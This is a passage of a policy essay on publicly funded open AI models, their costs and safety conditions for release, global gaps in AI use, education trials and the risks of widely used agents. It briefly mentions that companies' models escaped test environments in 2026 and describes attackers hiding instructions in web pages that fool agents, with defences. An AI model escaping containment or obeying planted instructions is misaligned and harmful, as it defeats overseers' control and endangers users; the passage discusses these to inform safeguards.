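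These are large sums for a university, but $100 million would pay for only about 36 training runs like Olmo 3's, with nothing left for staff, or a tenth of a single frontier run at the low figure of $1 billion. In *The fight to keep AI research in the open* (Heath, 2026), Konwinski talks of winning through open benchmarks, which influence what every developer tries to improve. He does not plan to outspend the companies. One of the institute's grants paid for a benchmark that Anthropic's chief executive mentioned when launching Claude 4. This influence costs little, but it doesn't give universities a frontier model of their own.

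In October, Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, still saw compute as the missing part. *The World Is Something We Make* (Recht, 2026) calls Ai2 and Marin "heroic, but vastly under-resourced". Marin is a platform for developing models in the open, created by the Stanford professor Percy Liang. Recht proposes that people donate and share idle computers. These could supply plenty of chips for preparing data and running small experiments. Training one large model that way would be much harder, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

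Anastasia Stasenko, who runs the AI company Pleias, doubts that the tradition of open-source software applies to open models at all. Stasenko (2026) argues in *The Commons we have not (yet) created* that wanting a commons "does not make it buildable". A volunteer can improve a piece of software on a laptop and send in the change, but anyone who wants to change how Olmo 3 was trained from the start needs another $2.75 million.

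Governments could pay instead. CERN is the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954 because none of them could afford the largest machines alone. Its members contribute according to national income, and each has one vote on its council. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" would apply the same arrangement to chips and models. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) suggests a more dispersed version, with university centres on several continents that share leadership, data, compute, models and staff. Such a network would probably have to run its largest training jobs at one site, for the same reason that limits Recht's plan.

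| Project | Money | Staff | Compute | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | $2.75 million for the final run, plus salaries | About 30 core contributors | 1,024 H100s for 56 days | One non-profit |
| Apertus | Over 10 million GPU-hours, shared with other models | Core team of 17, with dozens of contributors | Up to 4,096 GPUs | Two universities and a national computing centre |
| Research commons | Public, private and charitable; no total given | Leading researchers and operational staff | "Frontier-scale" | Not settled |
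| CERN for AI | Billions of dollars from member states | A permanent staff and visiting researchers | One very large site, or several linked ones | A council of governments |

CERN spends more than a billion Swiss francs a year. An AI project with the same budget could pay for about one cheap frontier training run a year and little else. Its members would also have to keep paying for new chips and models, because these age in a few years or less, while a particle accelerator stays useful for decades.

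### Whether universities should restore open science

In an HAI article, four Stanford professors argue that open science made modern AI possible. Researchers published the main method for training neural networks in the 1980s, and later shared the image collections and test questions that let everyone compare results. Companies have since pulled back from open science. Meta cut its research unit, and Google DeepMind began delaying some papers by six months. The professors think universities should take over because universities don't depend on selling products.

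Recht argues that research moves faster when groups share data, code and tests, because each can start from the best result so far. He credits this sharing with progress in image recognition and in predicting protein shapes, and argues that openness also allowed outsiders to audit the technology.

Universities deserve a little less credit than this suggests, because Google and Meta created TensorFlow and PyTorch, two of the most important free tools on the professors' list. This makes the companies' retreat more serious, since universities would have to replace their contributions as well.

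Universities may not have enough people to build open models. According to Heath, the leading companies paid two to three times as much as universities a decade ago and now pay more than ten times as much. If the 30 core contributors to a model like Olmo 3 cost $2 million a year each instead of $200,000, the annual wage bill would rise from $6 million to $60 million. The Stanford professors add that universities can't teach students to build large models without large teams and enough compute, so a shortage of staff now means fewer trained people later. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that society could also lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

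A public project can't attract staff by matching industry salaries, but it can offer the freedom to publish and a chance for students to work on a full training run, which few universities provide. Olmo and Apertus show that this is enough to staff a project that trains a modest-sized model, but not that it would be enough at the frontier.

The other common worry is that committees are slow. The American research resource took more than five years to go from a task force to an operations centre. The Swiss team expects to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027, about two years after the original, and its community lead acknowledges debate over how much of the country's public computing the project uses. A model built for studying training data can stay useful for years, so delay does it little harm. But a frontier project would fall behind if it waited six months for its members to agree on a budget.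 Such a project would need a small management team with several years of funding and the authority to start a training run without another vote.

### Whether a public project would add to the race

Olmo and Apertus are unlikely to make companies race harder, because both models are far behind the frontier. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. By that estimate, Olmo 3 took about 10²⁴ operations and the larger Apertus 1.5 about 7 × 10²⁴. Both are below the 10²⁵ at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

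A shared project that reached the frontier would be another developer that could have an accident, lose its weights to thieves or push rivals to hurry. Its supporters reasonably reply that one international project might replace several national ones, reducing the number of developers, and that a body without investors could more easily stop training when a test went badly. But governments also race for prestige and military advantage, so these benefits depend on members agreeing not to use what they learn in rival projects.

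Publishing the training methods is a separate danger. Recht hopes for a fully open model as good as Claude Opus 4.5, and expects engineers would learn within months to train it 1,000 times more efficiently. The model itself would add little danger today, since people can already download stronger ones. The more efficient methods might add a lot, because if they also worked for larger models, a training run that now costs $1 billion would cost $1 million, and many more groups could build a model without safeguards. Some of the efficiency would also help universities, which is why Recht wants it. Anyone who believes having few frontier developers keeps the public safer should worry more about these methods than about the weights of one public model.

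### Safety conditions and which would defeat the purpose

Public builders already accept some conditions on open release. Anyone who downloads Apertus 1.5 must agree to a use policy and share an email address, and the Swiss AI Initiative tests the model for knowledge useful in making weapons. The initiative doesn't supply an output filter. It advises users to install new weights every six months so that requests to delete personal data take effect, but it can't force them to. These measures would do little to contain a dangerous model, though they suit one with modest abilities.

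| Condition | Model for study or languages | Shared model near the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Test versions after hostile retraining | Affordable; keeps the purpose | Necessary |
| Protect the weights until the tests are finished | Short delay | Necessary |
| Filter dangerous material from the training text | Keeps the purpose if the filter is documented | Useful for biology, less so for hacking |
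| Keep weights closed above a stated ability | Would rarely apply | Keeps most of the purpose if outsiders can study the model |
| Never surpass existing open-weight models | Costs almost nothing | Defeats the purpose |
| Keep the data and methods secret from all outsiders | Defeats the purpose | Defeats the purpose |

A rule against surpassing existing open models is the simplest safeguard for Olmo and Apertus, since neither project aims to surpass them. But it would prohibit a frontier commons. Keeping data and methods secret would make a model built for study no better than Kimi K3 for tracing a falsehood to its source, and would make the commons another closed developer, funded by the public.

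The hardest condition to design is the one that requires the project to withhold the weights of any model above a stated level of ability. It fails if the project publishes everything else, because someone with the data and code for a model as cheap to train as Olmo 3 could rebuild the weights for a few million dollars, which any government and some criminal groups could afford. For a model above that level, the project would therefore also have to withhold the full training recipe. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results, so an AI laboratory that copied the convention word for word could not withhold the recipe.

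A shared project could handle each model like this:

1. Before training starts, it publishes the abilities it will test, the line for each, and who decides whether the model has crossed it.
2. It keeps the weights at one secure site, because every extra copy is another chance of theft, and member universities work on the model there or through a monitored connection.
3. It blocks the model's route to the internet during tests and names a person who can stop any run, because companies' models escaped from test environments in 2026.
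4. An outside team tests the model after hostile retraining and compares it with the best models people can already download.
5. If the model stays below every line, the project publishes the weights, data and code. If not, vetted researchers from any country can study it under supervision and publish their findings, apart from details that would help someone rebuild or misuse it.
6. The deciding body has to answer within 30 days and review a closed model every three months. Open-weight models might catch up in that time, which would weaken the reason for secrecy. It would not remove the reason if the model could still help someone cause mass deaths.

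The members of the panel that decides on release matter as much as its rules. Researchers who have spent two years on a model will want to publish it, and a government that paid for it may want to keep it for its own use. Companies also have interests in the decision. For example, the Laude Institute's board includes Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. His experience would help any project, but Google would gain if a public rival stayed closed. Most of the panel's members should therefore be people who neither built the model nor work for a competitor, and the panel should publish its reasons.

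## Bringing the use and benefits of AI to more people

Anyone can download Olmo or Apertus, but most people will never run a model themselves. They use AI through an app or a website, if at all. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*微软报告*, 2026).

### Who uses AI and what keeps others out

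Microsoft bases its estimates on anonymised data from its own platforms, scaled up to each country's population. Coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The measure also counts someone who asks a chatbot one question in three months the same as a programmer who uses one all day.

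| Period | Global North (mostly richer countries) | Global South (mostly poorer countries) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

The first two rows come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The gap is still widening in percentage points, but in the latest quarter the number of users grew by about 5% in both groups. One quarter is too short to show whether poorer countries have stopped falling behind.

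The gap widens sharply where output per person is below $20,000 a year, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. Income doesn't fully explain the gap. The United States builds many of the leading models but ranked only 21st in AI use in the second quarter, with 33% of working-age people using it, compared with 40.6% in South Korea. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports that Americans in rural counties use AI less than those in cities.

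Price is the most obvious barrier. A typical $20-a-month subscription costs $240 a year, nearly half of Malawi's economic output per person. Free versions help only people who have a device, electricity and an internet connection, and Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people lack at least some of these.

Language is another barrier. In countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages that models handle badly, fewer people use AI even after Microsoft adjusts for income and internet access. In *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), Microsoft partly credits better Asian-language models for rapid growth in South Korea, Thailand and Japan. Microsoft sells AI services, and other things changed in those countries too, but the explanation is plausible. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* identifies weak skills, management and institutions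 as further barriers.

Some people can afford AI and know how to use it but aren't allowed to. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China or Russia, and the US export order of June 2026 cut off users in friendly countries without warning. Some employers ban chatbots because staff might paste in confidential data, and some schools ban them because students might stop thinking for themselves. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites an experiment that gives the schools' fear some support. High school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version limited to tutoring avoided this harm.

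### Ways to widen use

A government can buy subscriptions for people. Estonia's AI Leap programme began in September 2025 with about 20,000 upper-secondary students, and University of Tartu researchers are studying how it affects students' thinking, according to *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education*. At $240 a year each, 20,000 accounts would cost $4.8 million a year, though a government can negotiate a discount. The main risk is paying for accounts that nobody uses. Companies also give subscriptions away. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of its cheaper ChatGPT Go plan, which cost the state nothing but let OpenAI decide what would happen after the year ended.

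A public body could instead run its own chat service. The non-profit Public AI Inference Utility does this on a small scale through a website that offers Apertus. At Moonshot's launch prices for Kimi K3.1 Pro, serving a person who asks ten questions a day would cost about $22 a year, assuming 500 tokens in each question and each answer. Serving ten million such people would cost about $220 million a year. People will ignore the service if its model is much worse than the free commercial ones, and they may not want a government to hold their conversations.

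Shared hosting of open-weight models is aimed more at institutions. A public centre runs the models, and hospitals, schools and small firms connect to them, much as California's colleges share GPUs. These institutions get much of the privacy and control of open weights without each buying its own chips. The centre doesn't need the largest models. On the index that Mozilla used, the best model that fits on a single server scored only ten points below the leader. Such projects often fail because of problems in daily operation. When Mozilla asked why developers had given up on open models, operational problems set them apart from developers who stayed, but cost did not.

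Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a more radical option in 2024, "universal basic compute". Everyone would own a share of a future model's computing power and could use, sell or donate it, for example to cancer research. No country has tried this. India comes closest. Its government subsidises GPUs that start-ups, researchers and students can rent for less than a dollar an hour, but they have to apply.

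Giving each of the world's eight billion people an allotment of computing worth $10 a month would cost $960 billion a year. Many poor people would sensibly sell theirs, which would turn the scheme into a cash payment whose value depends on the price of computing. The allotments would also give recipients no say over the chips or the model unless the scheme included voting rights.

Training people is much cheaper. The University of Helsinki and the company Reaktor have offered a free online course, *Elements of AI*, since 2018, and more than a million people have signed up. But voluntary courses tend to attract people who are already curious, and signing up doesn't show that someone has learned to use AI well.

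For poorly served languages, a small model built for one purpose may do more good than access to a large one. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa use a model that diagnoses diseases from photographs of cassava leaves and runs on a phone without a signal. The World Bank favours this kind of affordable "small AI" for developing countries. Much of the cost of a speech model is in collecting recordings and paying fluent speakers to check the results. A project can fail because it has too few recordings or speakers, or because nobody pays to maintain the model.

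Governments could also tax AI companies, or own shares in them, and give people the proceeds. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The 2025 payment was $1,000, and paying every American the same amount would cost about $340 billion. People could spend the money on what they need most, which may not be AI. But Alaska's politicians have often paid less than the original formula would have given, to free up money for other things. A national dividend also wouldn't reach people in Malawi, whose government can't easily tax the profits of companies in California.

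### What governments have promised

In February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. It included a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, meant to widen access to basic AI resources, and plans for a shared collection of useful applications that other countries could copy. Both are voluntary, and neither requires rich countries to provide funding.

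In 2024 the UN General Assembly urged members to help developing countries gain access to AI. In August 2025 it set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, but neither body supplies computers or subscriptions. At the New Delhi summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. That is about 75 cents for each of the four billion people who lack the basics needed to use AI. The fund could pay for expertise and some shared computing centres, but not for electricity and internet connections for that many people.

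### Whether access helps people learn

Some of the best evidence on what happens when people get access to AI comes from education. Researchers measure the effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely scores vary. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

| Trial | Participants | How they used AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 students in 48 classrooms | In lessons that teachers planned, for about 15 hours | +0.26 SD in mathematics |
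| Tennessee | Students in 18 middle schools over two years | Optional help during remedial practice | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year in mathematics |
| University of Maryland | 2,379 students of 30 instructors | Optional assistant on the course website | −0.37 SD in final grades, among sections of the same course |
| 19 universities | 7,200 students in 55 classes | Tools that each instructor designed | +0.32 SD in exams |

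*Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial at 12 schools in Sierra Leone, where researchers randomly chose half of the mathematics classrooms in each grade to use Gemini. Over eight weeks, teachers in those classrooms used it in half of their mathematics lessons. They set the goals, had students work in pairs on one device, and then led a class discussion. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on test scores runs from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, so the true gain could be small or very large. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company ran the tests and scored them without knowing who had used Gemini.

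Students with higher starting scores gained more, with each additional standard deviation (SD) adding 0.195 SD to the benefit. At that rate, a student 1 SD above average would gain about 0.45 SD, and one 1 SD below average only about 0.06 SD. So the lessons could raise the average score while widening the gap within a class. Teachers in the comparison classrooms received the same training, so training alone can't explain the result. But the trial can't show how much of the gain came from Gemini and how much from pair work and planned lessons.

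In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low randomly assigned one or two of the three grades in each school to use Khan Academy, a website for practising mathematics, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The gains were about the size expected from earlier studies of Khan Academy without AI. Almost every student tried the tutor, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy has since redesigned the site so that the tutor starts automatically.

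The programme cost about $15 per student per year, or roughly $21 for each 0.1 SD of learning. Human tutoring produces about 0.3 SD on average, so at an assumed $3,000 per student, the same gain costs $1,000. This comparison is biased in the software's favour because the software ran in sessions that the schools already staffed. Even so, a small benefit can be worth buying at that price.

The Maryland result is harder to interpret. In autumn 2025, the university randomly assigned 15 of the 30 instructors to add an AI assistant to their courses (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues found that student performance fell by 0.37 SD among sections of the same course and by 0.29 SD across all courses, though the second result was not significant at the usual 5% level. Students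 also took part less in online course activities, and the estimated losses were more than twice as large for those whose parents had not gone to university.

But only about 15% of the students offered the assistant ever used it, as Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* If the whole effect came from using it, those students would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations each, which is not believable. Instructors may have taught or graded differently, or the two small groups of instructors may have differed by chance. Most instructors also left the assistant in a mode that gives answers directly. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutoring does harm, though it is still a good reason not to assume that access helps.

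*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which instructors received technical support to build whatever AI tools they thought would help their own students. The tools included practice tutors, coaches that asked questions, and simulated business meetings. They raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 SD (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59). Engagement and satisfaction did not measurably change. The classes were mostly in applied science and mathematics, and the trial was too small to show which tools worked best.

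AI may teach about as well as a person when students actually work with it. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. But its definition of "equivalent" allowed a difference of up to 0.25 standard deviations, almost as large as the whole effect in Sierra Leone.

The trials differ too much in age group, subject and tests to show why some succeeded and others failed, but the larger gains came where teachers organised the use of AI. A ministry with a fixed budget would probably do better to buy fewer accounts and give teachers time to plan lessons around them. It should also check results separately for weaker students, who may gain almost nothing even when the average rises.

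### How much of the benefit needs the newest model

The students in Sierra Leone used Gemini 2.5 Pro and then Gemini 3.0 Pro, which are now about a year or more behind the newest models. Models of that standard should still work for the same lower-secondary mathematics lessons, at a lower price.

The cost of using AI to reach a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026). Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later. The cost falls by 66% a quarter when an ability is new, slowing to 32% a quarter after two years.

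*The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of a fixed level of performance falls more slowly, by 5 to 10 times a year, while the cost of running the newest models rises 3 to 18 times a year. Mozilla found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. But in August 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so some of today's low prices may not last.

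People who mainly need translation or help with letters and school exercises can get most of the benefit from a cheaper model. Some may not need a company's service, because the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. The newest models matter more for long software projects, difficult research and finding security flaws, where a slightly weaker model may fail completely.

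### A year's delay compared with a subsidy

Suppose a country has two million AI users and another million people who could start using AI with help. A year-old model is worth $120 a year to each user, and the newest one is worth $150. Delaying the newest model by a year would then cost existing users $30 each, or $60 million in total.

The government could also pay for the million newcomers to use AI. Suppose the newest model costs $26 per person per year and a year-old one costs $2, in line with a 13-fold fall in price. Devices, connections and training add $30 per person either way. These amounts are invented, but the two rates of use in the table come from the trials. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students used Gemini for at least the 12 hours requested, while Maryland's rate was 15%.

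| Choice | Benefit | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the newest model by a year | −$60m | $0 | −$60m |
| Subsidise the year-old model, 69% use it | $83m | $32m | +$51m |
| Subsidise the newest model, 69% use it | $104m | $56m | +$48m |
| Subsidise the year-old model, 15% use it | $18m | $32m | −$14m |

A well-run subsidy makes up for most of the loss from the delay, though the people who benefit are different from those who lose. Its benefits cover its cost only if at least 27% of the newcomers use the year-old model. Support now accounts for most of that cost, so a further fall in the price of AI would save at most $2 per person.

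The delay itself is worthwhile if it prevents more than $60 million of expected harm. That threshold depends heavily on how much better the newest model is. If that model were worth $240 a year to each user instead of $150, the delay would cost $240 million, and no subsidy in the table would come close to replacing that loss.

### Where waiting does harm

Medicine is the clearest example of the harm that delayed access can do. If a new model would help hospitals save 1,000 lives a year, a six-month delay would lead to about 500 more deaths, which no later subsidy could reverse. Hospitals would need time to test the model before relying on it, so a developer may prevent many of these deaths by letting them begin trials while it is still working on safeguards for public use.

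Delays in science can build up because researchers use one result to reach the next. In security, defenders need a strong model most when attackers already have one, as Hugging Face found when it was hacked. Doctors, scientists and security staff use AI on behalf of many other people, so giving them trusted access can bring much of the benefit before a general release. Trusted access has to include small hospitals and universities in poor countries, or the harm from waiting will fall mainly on the people they serve.

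### When millions of people use agents

An agent is an AI system that acts for its user, for example by sending emails, booking appointments or paying bills. Small error rates matter more when many people use agents. If ten million people each let an agent take 20 actions a day, and one action in 100,000 goes seriously wrong, the agents will make 2,000 serious mistakes a day.

Many of these mistakes could also happen at once. Agents read web pages and messages, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. If a government gives everyone the same agent, an instruction that fools one person's agent may fool everyone's. Buying from at least two suppliers would reduce the damage, as would spending limits and requiring users to confirm any payment or deletion.

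Agents can also crowd out people who don't have them. If 100,000 patients told their agents to check a hospital's website every minute for a cancelled appointment, the site would receive 144 million requests a day, and a patient who phoned in the morning would find every free slot taken. The hospital could limit automated requests and keep some appointments for people who call, but it would have to do so before most of its patients had agents.
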